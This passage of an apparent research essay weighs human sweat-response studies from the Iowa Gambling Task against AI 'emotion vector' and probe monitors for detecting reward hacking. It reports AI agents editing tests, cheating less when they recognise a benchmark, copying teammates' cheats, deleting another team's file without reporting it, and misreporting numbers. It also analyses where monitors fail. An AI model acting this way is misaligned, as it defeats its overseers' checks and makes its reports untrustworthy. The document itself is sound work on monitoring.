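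Dunn and colleagues still consider the sweating response reasonably reliable, since most studies that measured it found more sweating before choices from the bad decks. But they think it is unclear what the response represents, and that Damasio's theory needs better evidence to remain tenable.

### A bad option, large stakes or knowledge

Three main explanations remain for why players sweat more before choosing from a losing deck. The sweat may mark the deck as a bad option, as Damasio proposed. It may reflect how much money the next card could win or lose. Or it may be a bodily effect of what the player already knows. More than one could be true, because a player who remembers the $1,250 penalty knows that deck B is dangerous and also has a lot of money at stake on the next card.

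The explanations predict different experimental results. If sweating marks bad options, people should sweat more before a losing deck than before a winning one with equally large swings, whereas if it reflects the stakes, they should sweat equally before both. To test whether sweating comes from knowledge, experimenters could tell players all the payoffs before the first card. If it does, players should sweat from the start, but if it is a marker learned from experience, they would need some losses first.

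The evidence so far best supports the view that the sweating reflects the size of the stakes, because it changed when Tomb and colleagues changed the stakes. The sweating may also reflect what the player already knows, since nobody in these disputes showed that it came before the knowledge. The view that sweating marks a bad option is the hardest to defend without a further signal to separate good options from bad ones.

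In the original game, the decks with the largest swings also lose overall, so an observer could use the response as a warning whichever explanation is right. With the payoffs that Tomb and colleagues used, an observer who did the same would have stopped people from making their best choices.

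## Replications of anticipatory arousal in people

Bechara and colleagues reported that healthy players sweat more before choosing from losing decks. Since then, about 20 studies have measured skin conductance in healthy people playing the same card game, and a few researchers have used other games. To be useful as a warning, sweating would need to predict single choices. Even if players sweat slightly more on average before bad choices, their sweating on a single trial might barely predict the choice that follows.

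### How big the difference is

The fullest summary of the studies on healthy players is a 2019 meta-analysis by Simonovic and colleagues. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (Wright and Rakow, 2023) reports its two effect estimates with their sample sizes. Across 15 studies and 1,147 people, stronger sweat responses before choosing were associated with better play (r = 0.22). Across eight studies and 678 people, players sweated more before choosing from bad decks than from good ones, but this effect was only r = 0.10. These correlations correspond to about 5% and 1% of the variance.

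A warning would depend on the smaller of the two effects, a correlation of 0.10. If good and bad choices are equally common, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56, barely better than guessing.

Even that estimate may be too high. Two small experiments by Wagar and Dixon found medium to large differences, while the other six studies found small ones or none. The results were lopsided in a way that suggests some null results went unpublished. Another 26 null results would make the pooled effect non-significant. Ottaviani and Vandone's study supplied 445 of the 678 people.

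Simonovic and colleagues scored the 20 studies in their review on methods and measurements, and judged the overall quality to be good. The scores had no clear relation to the size of the effects. The good rating seems generous, because none of the studies reported whether its sample was large enough to detect the effect, and only two reported controlling the room temperature, which can distort skin conductance. Most studies measured sweating in the five seconds before a choice, but some used windows of up to ten seconds, which are more likely to include reactions to the previous card.

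Most of the samples were also far too small to detect a weak correlation. Wright and Rakow calculate that a study needs 783 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, but the median study in the meta-analysis had about 40. By the same calculation, a study of that size would detect such a correlation about one time in ten. A small study that finds no correlation is therefore weak evidence against Damasio's theory, which could be true even if the effect is tiny. It is stronger evidence against using sweating as a warning, because a signal strong enough to act on should show up in a few dozen people who each make a hundred choices.

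### Sweating and knowledge in the same players

The Iowa researchers claimed that players begin sweating before they know which decks are bad. Maia and McClelland had questioned their players closely but hadn't measured sweat. At the University of Nottingham, Fernie and Tunney did both in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic* (2013).

The 32 participants, mostly postgraduate students, played for real money. After the first 20 cards and then after every ten, half answered the open questions from the Iowa experiment and half filled in Maia and McClelland's detailed questionnaire. Before each choice, players had to spend five seconds considering the decks while the researchers recorded their skin conductance. The computer played "Yippee!" for wins and "Doh!" for losses, and these sounds also marked the timing of each event on the recording.

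The researchers scored 27 of the players as knowing enough to guide their choices, starting on average at around card 40. These players chose significantly more from the good decks only after that point. Their sweating before a choice did not differ significantly between decks before or after they had this knowledge, so they learned to play well without any anticipatory signal that the electrodes could detect. Reactions to the previous card don't seem to have hidden such a signal, since players sweated no more before a choice that followed a loss than before one that followed a win.

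Sweating after a card was more informative. Before players knew which decks were bad, they sweated more after penalties from those decks than they did later. Once they knew, they sweated more after wins from the bad decks than after wins from the good ones, which Fernie and Tunney suggest could be relief at escaping a penalty. Such reactions may help people learn, but they come too late to warn of the choice that caused them.

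The figure of 40 cards depends on how the researchers scored the answers. They counted players who answered the open questions as having knowledge from the first time they showed it, but counted players who filled in the questionnaire only from the point where they also showed it in every later round. Under the first rule, all the questionnaire players would have had some knowledge by about card 22, leaving very little time for sweating to come first. Before players had the knowledge, average sweating was also slightly higher for the bad decks, as in the Iowa data, and 32 players are too few to rule out a small difference.

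Fernie and Tunney describe two earlier studies with different results. In one, by Gutbrod and colleagues, healthy players chose well long before their sweating differed between decks. In the other, by Guillaume and colleagues, players sweated more before choosing from bad decks. The better players had a larger difference in sweating and more accurate knowledge of the game, but these two measures were unrelated. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people sweat only because of what they know. However, Guillaume and colleagues tested knowledge only at the end of the game, so they couldn't establish whether the knowledge or the difference in sweating came first.

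### Playing to lose, balloons and money machines

*Go for broke* (Wright, Rakow and Russo, 2017) separated bad options from large stakes in a new way, by changing the aim of the game. The cards stayed the same, but in one version players tried to lose as much money as possible, which made A and B the right decks to choose. In that version, players should have sweated more before choosing from C and D if sweating marks options that are bad for the player, but more before choosing from A and B if it reflects the stakes.

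Players learned to choose well in both versions, but their sweating before a pick was not consistently higher or lower when the deck was wrong for their aim. This counts against the idea that sweating marks bad options. It is less of a problem for the idea that sweating reflects the stakes, which predicts more sweating before the wrong decks in one version and before the right decks in the other.

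*An influential theory about emotion and decision-making just failed a new test* (Jarrett, 2017) describes three studies in which Wright and Rakow used a different game. Dozens of participants pumped up a balloon on a screen, earning more points with each pump. They could bank the points at any time, but lost them if the balloon burst first. Players repeatedly decided whether to take a growing risk or stop, which is closer to the situation of an agent that keeps failing its tests than choosing between four decks is. Players sweated more after a burst, but how much they were sweating was not associated with whether they next pumped or banked.

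In their 2023 experiments, Wright and Rakow made the stakes equal. Players chose repeatedly between two "money machines" on a screen and won or lost 10 points each time. They won half the time on one machine. On the other, they won 70% of the time for the first 40 choices and 30% of the time after that. The first experiment ended after 100 choices. The second ran for 200, and the changing machine's win rate returned to 70% after choice 120. Each experiment had 36 people.

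The researchers then tested whether sweating in the two seconds before a choice predicted whether the player would pick the better machine. The table gives the odds ratio, the number by which the odds of a good choice are multiplied when skin conductance rises by one unit. A value below 1 means players sweated more before bad choices, as Damasio's theory predicts.

| Experiment | Choices | Odds ratio | p |
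|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1–40 | 0.60 | 0.017 |
| First | 41–100 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Second | 1–40 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Second | 41–120 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Second | 121–200 | 1.10 | 0.58 |

Only the first of these results was significant, and it disappeared when the researchers controlled for whether a choice was among the first 20 or the second 20. The stage of the game may therefore explain this result. Dunn and colleagues had suspected that it explained some of the difference in the Iowa data.

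The reaction to outcomes was also inconsistent. In the first experiment, players sweated more after losses than after wins, although this difference also disappeared once the researchers controlled for the stage of the game. In the second, they sweated more after wins. The two experiments were almost identical, and Wright and Rakow decline to speculate about why the results differed. An observer who had learned from the first group that more sweating indicates a loss would have misread the second group.

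Defenders of the theory could object that this game doesn't require somatic markers. Players saw what both machines paid each time, so they could do well by switching whenever the other machine had paid more, without forming a feeling about either. Wright and Rakow accept that the theory may apply only when people have to judge each option separately.

### A disgusting picture on the decks

Emotion can change people's choices without any measurable sweating beforehand. Priolo, D'Alessandro and colleagues added a disgusting picture to the Iowa game in *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty* (PLOS ONE, 2024). Of their 134 players, 42 saw the picture whenever they chose a good deck, 46 whenever they chose a bad deck, and 46 played the ordinary game.

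The picture made players less likely to choose the good decks, but only for about the first 20 cards. It made no difference when it appeared on the bad decks. The researchers suggest that players learned to ignore it as they worked out which decks paid.

Neither skin conductance nor heart rate before a choice differed between good and bad decks in any of the groups, and neither changed over the course of the game. These results cover 94 people for skin conductance and 115 for heart rate, after exclusions that were mostly due to technical problems with the recordings. Players' pupils gradually narrowed in two of the groups, but the narrowing did not differ before good and bad choices, so players may have been getting used to the task.

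Priolo and colleagues found equally flat bodily readings in players who saw a picture on the good decks and in players of the ordinary game. They treat the flat readings in the picture group as support for their prediction that the picture would stop players from developing a clear bodily signal, but the comparison gives no reason to think the picture flattened the readings. The simpler conclusion is that disgust influenced some early choices without showing up in the measurements. The steering experiments on Claude do not rule out the same outcome with emotion vectors.

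### What averaging hides

Many of the older studies averaged each player's sweating over the whole game. Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025) argue in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models* that this is partly why the results conflict.

A typical analysis reduces each player's 100 choices to two numbers, their average sweating and their share of cards from bad decks, and looks for a correlation across players. But Damasio's theory is about what happens within one person from one choice to the next, and the correlation within a person can run in the opposite direction from the one across players. Suppose Ann sweats a lot throughout the game and takes 30% of her cards from bad decks, while Ben sweats little and takes 60%. Comparing the two suggests that sweating goes with good play. Yet both might sweat more than usual just before they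 take a card from a bad deck. Inferring what happens within individuals from averages across a group is called the ecological fallacy.

Average sweating also partly reflects how much someone concentrates on the task. People who concentrate more probably play better too, so average sweating could correlate with performance across players without any somatic marker. This may not fully explain the pooled correlation of 0.22, because most of the studies behind it measured how much more players sweated before bad decks than before good ones.

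To separate the two relationships, Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues use a multilevel model, which analyses every choice while allowing players to differ:

log-odds of a bad deck = b₀ + b₁t + b₂x̄ + b₃(x − x̄)

Here t is the card's position in the game, x is the player's sweating before that card, and x̄ is that player's average sweating. The coefficient b₂ compares players who sweat more with players who sweat less. For a warning, the coefficient that matters is b₃, because it compares moments when a player sweats more with moments when the same player sweats less.

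They tested the multilevel model on simulated data for 80 players, whose true values they had set. When b₂ was zero, an ordinary regression on the averages gave almost the same result whether b₃ was −0.3 or +0.3 (0.022 and 0.021), so it couldn't distinguish sweating that precedes good choices from sweating that precedes bad ones. The multilevel model estimated b₃ at −0.29 in the first case and +0.24 in the second.

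The researchers then reanalysed real data from 49 people who played the ordinary game in an earlier experiment by Priolo and colleagues. The original analysis had found no significant link between sweating and choice. In the reanalysis, when a player's sweating was one standard deviation higher than usual for them, the odds that they would take a bad card were 1.14 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.28). The comparison between players pointed in the opposite direction but was not significant (odds ratio 0.94).

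This is the best evidence from these studies that sweating predicts single choices, but the effect is very small. The model lets the effect change during the game, and because t starts at zero, the odds ratio of 1.14 is the estimate for the first card. It falls to about 1.04 by the middle of the game and 0.95 by the end. The decline was not quite significant (p = 0.07), but the effect was distinguishable from zero only in roughly the first 30 cards. Even at the first card, a typical player's chance of taking a bad deck would rise only from about 55% to 58%. Acting on a difference of that size would mean interrupting nearly as many good choices as bad ones.

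The timing also fits the theory poorly. The fitted effect is largest on the first card, before the player has any experience to learn a marker from. That could be an artifact of fitting a straight line. But on the early cards, decks A and B also offer bigger wins and have not yet produced their worst losses, so excitement about the larger sums would explain the result just as well.

Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues still consider the hypothesis promising. They suggest that sweating may begin as a signal of risk that the player doesn't yet understand, and later steer the player towards the safer decks. Their data offer some support for the early signal but don't yet establish that sweating later influences choices. They also note that even the theory's supporters consider the evidence that bodily signals influence decisions to be its weakest part. Their result comes from one small dataset,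 without a plan registered in advance, in a paper meant mainly to demonstrate the method. Wright and Rakow had also tried to predict single choices from sweating, and found nothing reliable.

An observer couldn't apply this model during a game, because the average x̄ includes sweating from cards the player hasn't reached yet.

### Arousal before unpredictable events

Averaging can also create an apparent warning signal when no warning is possible. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Mossbridge and colleagues reported that people's arousal rises slightly before emotional stimuli that arrive at random and so can't be predicted. Some later experiments failed to replicate this result.

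One explanation, known as expectation bias, requires no foresight. Suppose people grow tenser with each calm picture, because they feel an emotional one is due, and relax once it arrives. Each person sees three pictures, each equally likely to be calm (C) or emotional (E). Their tension equals the number of calm pictures they have just seen in a row.

If the pictures come in the order calm, calm, emotional, tension before them is 0, 1 and 2. It averages 2 before the emotional picture and 0.5 before the calm ones, a difference of 1.5. Across the six possible orders that contain both kinds of picture, the average difference is 0.5, which looks like a premonition. But if we pool every picture from all eight possible orders, the average tension is 5/12 before both kinds. The difference appears only because the analysis averages within each person first, which excludes anyone who saw only one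 kind of picture. The difference shrinks as the sequences get longer but never reaches zero.

A "desperate" reading that rises with each failed test could create a similar illusion if the hack usually comes at the end of the run. Readings before hacks would be higher than those before honest steps simply because they came later.

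## Lead time, false alarms and confounds across the cases

The table compares the main signals. In the rows about people, the act is choosing a card or a machine.

| Signal | System | Measured before the act? | Lead time | False-positive rate | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" vector | Claude Sonnet 4.5, list-summing run | Yes, in one selected run | Rose over several failed attempts; spiked with the first thought of cheating | Unknown | Repeated failure |
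| "Desperate" vector | Claude Mythos Preview, false proof | Yes, in one selected run | Blurred by a 500-token average | Unknown; a similar rise in the broken-tool run ended in an apology | Repeated failure |
| Positive vectors high, negative ones low | Claude Mythos Preview, destructive actions | Yes | One turn | Unknown | Approach of any action |
| Negative vectors | Claude Mythos Preview, answer thrashing | No | None | Unknown | Reaction to the error |
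| Trained probe | Gemma 3 12B, blackmail | Yes | Only near the end of the reasoning | Unknown | Written reasoning |
| Reward-hacking score | Qwen agents in a household game | Yes | One step | About 19% of steps without an exploit | Which version of the model was running |
| Trained probe | Three models that fall into loops | On two of the three | Median of 137 to 232 tokens on those two | Unknown | Early alarms by chance |
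| Transcript monitor | Agents in METR's dataset | No, it read finished runs | Not measured | 5% | Hidden reasoning |
| Sweating | People, Iowa Gambling Task | Yes | Up to five seconds | Unknown; AUC about 0.56 | Size of the stakes |
| Sweating | People, money machines | Yes | Two seconds | No reliable signal | Stage of the game |

None of the emotion vectors has a known false-positive rate. The two signals with known rates are a language model that reads the transcript and a score trained on examples of hacking.

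### How much warning to expect

An emotion vector will probably give little or no warning before the first mention of a hack. Its spike in Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests a lead of a few tokens at best, and its earlier rise followed test failures that a program could detect from the log.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the models it tested often cheated without reasoning about it in their chain of thought. Such runs have no first mention of the cheat, so lead time has to be measured from the edit or the submission.

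The prospects are better for the edit, partly because an agent's software runs a command only after the model has finished writing it. If the software also waits for the monitor's result, an alarm halfway through the command still comes in time to protect the test file. A person could not react that fast, because at 50 tokens per second a lead of 137 to 232 tokens lasts about three to five seconds, roughly the window in which the Iowa researchers measured sweating.

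An operator may have minutes or hours before a model submits its work. Claude Mythos Preview went over its trivial proof 56 times before presenting it, which would have given a person time to read the transcript. By then, however, an operator can also inspect the work itself.

When agents work in a team, a warning may have to come before the other agents can see the hack. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that shared a record of their submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. An alarm that stops a bad submission from being accepted but leaves it in the shared record may therefore come too late to stop the cheating from spreading.

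### Hacks that may show no rise

The "desperate" vector's activation rose after failed attempts, so it may not rise at all in a model that cheats without failing first, such as an agent that plans from the start to edit the tests. If the agent has learned that the trick works, it may also be less likely to represent its situation as desperate. In the list-summing run, activation fell once the shortcut had passed the tests, and it might start at that low level in a model that expects to pass.

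Vaid's results suggest how common such hacks could be. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. Some of them may have failed at the problem first. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen only an empty record. Vaid did not measure activations, so emotion-like signals may still have risen in these agents, but an agent can copy a method that has already worked without first failing repeatedly.

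Other hacks have no clear starting point. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that, in a speed test with exploitable flaws, Claude Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of work outside the timed part of the program and tuned its code to the test data. Each step could pass for ordinary optimisation. A researcher would have to pick a token at which the cheating began, and choosing a later one could make a late alarm count as early.

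An agent can also cheat by being careless with other people's property. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The description gives no sign that the agent struggled. The deletion resembles the destructive actions by Claude Mythos Preview, which tended to follow higher positive readings and lower negative ones.

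### How often models cheat now

Current cheating rates range from under 1% to more than 60%. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in the same tests, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

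A model's cheating rate can vary widely between tasks. On a benchmark still in development, peralice found rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5, but calls the work very tentative. Opus 5.5 never cheated in Ozer and Nti's experiment. Its reported rate is therefore 0%, 4.1% or about 30%, depending on the source.

Prompts matter about as much. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking. On impossible tasks in a computer's graphical interface, its rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with such a prompt. But the same kind of prompt raised the older Claude Opus 4.6's rate on the interface tasks from 24.0% to 31.6%.

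Tests on cybersecurity tasks show a similar spread. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in AISI's tests, with 475 runs per model, cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, prompts against cheating increased the rate in four models.

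Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in the original emotion-vector experiments, never cheated in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts. The highest cheating rate among the 13 models was 13.9%. On those tasks, any alarm based on Claude Sonnet 4.5's "desperate" vector would have been false, even if the vector predicted cheating well on other tasks.

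A hacking rate measured in a test may not apply in deployment either. In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. An operator who measures the base rate in tests that the model recognises as tests could greatly underestimate how many hacks the monitor has to catch.

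Labelling errors also affect the count of false alarms. peralice skimmed the Fable 5.2 runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating and at first suspected bugs in the grader, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its code. A reviewer who stopped at the first impression would record a correct alarm as a false one.

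### What these rates do to precision

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of hacks and raises an alarm on 5% of honest runs. The best transcript monitors did about this well on finished runs in METR's dataset, but there is no comparable result for an emotion vector. The formula for precision gives these results for 10,000 runs:

| Base rate | Hacks | Hacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
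| 5% | 500 | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between rows of the table, because nearly all the runs are honest in each one. Catching more hacks would not help much, since even a monitor that caught them all would have a precision of only 17% at a base rate of 1%. For the monitor in the table to reach 50% precision at a base rate of 0.1%, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 3,700 independent honest runs without a false alarm, by the method Gao used to set a minimum number of test runs.

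Uncertainty about the base rate makes precision uncertain too. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5's base rate, which corresponds to a precision between 16% and 58% for this hypothetical monitor. At the 30% base rate that peralice found, precision would be 87%. So even if most alarms were correct when a developer tested the monitor on tempting tasks, most could be false when an operator used it on everyday work.

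In a team of agents, the base rate also depends on what each agent has seen. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The imaginary monitor would have a precision of 93% in the first group and 25% in the second. A record of which agents had seen a cheat would itself give a useful warning before those agents started work.

### False alarms over 200 steps

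The table uses a false-positive rate per run. If the monitor instead has a 1% false-positive rate per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in an honest run of 200 independent steps is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

About 87% of honest runs would therefore contain at least one false alarm. To reduce that share to 5%, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one honest step in 3,900.

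Steps in a real run resemble one another, so false alarms usually cluster and affect fewer runs. If the 200 steps formed 20 blocks of ten, and all the steps in a block always gave the same result, 18% of honest runs would have a false alarm. If every step in a run gave the same result, 1% would.

Clustering also weakens the common remedy of waiting for two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent from step to step, that rule would cut the share of honest runs with an alarm from 87% to about 2%. If half of all false alarms were followed by another on the next step, with the average still at 1% of steps, the rule would cut the share only from about 64% to about 40%.

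A desperation monitor's false alarms would probably cluster in runs with many failures. Its false-positive rate could look acceptable when averaged over all honest runs but be very high on the difficult ones. Operators should therefore measure the rate separately for runs with few failures and runs with many.

### Repeated failure as a common cause

Repeated failure can raise the "desperate" reading and also make cheating more likely. The two will then go together even if the reading adds nothing to what the failures already reveal. Suppose there are 1,000 runs, half with few failed tests and half with many:

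| Failed tests | Runs | Alarms | Hacks | Hacks with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 500 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Many | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 450 | 110 | 81 |

The hacking rate is 2% among runs with few failures and 20% among runs with many, whether or not there is an alarm. Across all runs, 18% of those with an alarm end in a hack, compared with 5% of those without one, because alarms are more common in runs with many failures.

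A program that flagged every run with many failed tests would do better here than the emotion vector. It would flag 500 runs and catch 100 of the 110 hacks, with a precision of 20%. A failure counter is therefore the minimum comparison for any desperation monitor. It could use the number of failed tests, the number of failures since the last success and the number of steps so far, all of which are in the log.

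The evidence on how well a count of failures predicts cheating is mixed. Repeated failure and criticism increased cheating in Ozer and Nti's experiment, but Ghosh found that the number of consecutive failures barely separated cheating runs from others. Ghosh's setting would therefore be a good test for an emotion vector, because a vector that predicted cheating there would have to be detecting something other than the number of failures.

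A stricter test compares the reading from each hacking run with the reading from an honest run on the same task, after the same number of failures. This requires a model that cheats in some runs but not all. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in every run of Ozer and Nti's experiment, so there were no honest runs to match. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and at that rate collecting 50 hacks would take about 6,250 runs.

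Comparing only runs with the same number of failures can hide a real effect of desperation. Anthropic suggests that some undesirable behaviour "may be downstream of representations of negative affect". If failures cause desperation and desperation causes cheating, matching on failures removes part of that effect. This matters to a researcher trying to explain why models cheat, but not to an operator who already has the failure count and needs to know only what the vector adds to it.

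The stage of the game is a similar confound in the card games, because players tend to sweat more and choose worse early on. Fernie and Tunney checked for reactions to the previous card. An equivalent check for models is to compare readings after failed and passed tests before looking at whether the model cheats.

### Other causes of a high reading

Emotional text from a user or a character can raise an alarm that has nothing to do with the agent's own task. Priolo and colleagues used a rough counterpart in people, a disgusting picture that had no bearing on whether a deck paid. A researcher could test for this problem by running the same task with an angry customer email and with a neutral one that contains the same facts. If the reading changes but the cheating rate doesn't, the monitor is responding to the email's tone.

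Reading just the tokens that the agent writes would be only a partial solution, because the agent may repeat or discuss other people's emotions, or describe its own work dramatically. In the broken-tool run, one of Claude Mythos Preview's code comments began "Desperate hack", so a search for either word would have raised the same false alarm.

High stakes can raise the emotion-like signal without making cheating more likely, much as they increased sweating before good choices in Tomb and colleagues' altered card game. A comparable experiment on models would separately vary the stakes and whether the task can be solved honestly. The most informative condition would be a solvable task with a severe threat attached, because a monitor that raises alarms there is responding to the threat. A monitor that raises no alarm on an impossible task with low stakes may miss hacks.

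Task difficulty is harder to separate from cheating, because impossible tasks give an agent more reason to cheat. Researchers can compare runs of the same task, just as Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues compared each player's sweating with that player's own average. Researchers should also hold out whole families of tasks when they train a monitor or choose its threshold, and use those families for the final test.

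Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating on peralice's benchmark came from two environments, so a probe that only detected those environments could score well even on new runs. Holding out only some runs of each task would therefore not be enough to test the probe.

Researchers who start from hacks and look backwards risk selection bias. They may find a rise in the reading before each hack but miss the same rise in runs that ended honestly. Similar problems in human research include expectation bias in the studies of arousal before random pictures, and unpublished null results. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing a batch of runs before knowing how they end, fixing the threshold, and counting every alarm. They also need readings from the honest runs at steps as late as those before the hacks.

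### Uses for an imprecise alarm

Poor precision is acceptable when the alarm only decides which runs someone reads first. At a base rate of 1%, a reviewer who reads 100 random runs will find one hack on average. If the reviewer instead reads 100 runs flagged by the imaginary monitor, with its 14% precision, they will find 14 on average. Even at a base rate of 0.1%, where 98 of every 100 alarms are false, a reviewer will find hacks about 16 times as fast by reading flagged runs as by reading random ones. An emotion vector would be worth using for this only if it ranked runs better than failure count does.

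Emotion vectors may be better suited to finding impossible or broken tasks. The operator can combine many attempts at the same task, so individual false alarms matter less. Suppose the alarm goes off in 5% of attempts at working tasks and 40% of attempts at broken ones. With 20 independent attempts at each task, a rule that flags any task with at least four alarms would catch 98% of the broken tasks and wrongly flag 1.6% of the working ones. Difficult but solvable tasks would cause more mistakes than these chance false alarms, but a person can check a flagged task without interrupting any agent.

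Stopping an agent automatically requires much better precision. With the imaginary monitor and a base rate of 1%, about six of every seven stopped runs would be honest. If a monitor had a 1% false-positive rate at each of 200 independent steps, it would interrupt most honest runs. Long, difficult tasks would be interrupted most, and people often want agents for those tasks.

A temporary hold is more practical. When the monitor raises an alarm, the software can delay an edit to the tests or an irreversible command while a second model reads the transcript. If the second check also catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, and the two make unrelated mistakes, precision at a base rate of 1% rises from 14% to 72%, while the share of hacks caught falls from 80% to 64%. The actual gain in precision would probably be smaller, because a transcript full of failures and complaints could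 lead both checks to flag an honest run.
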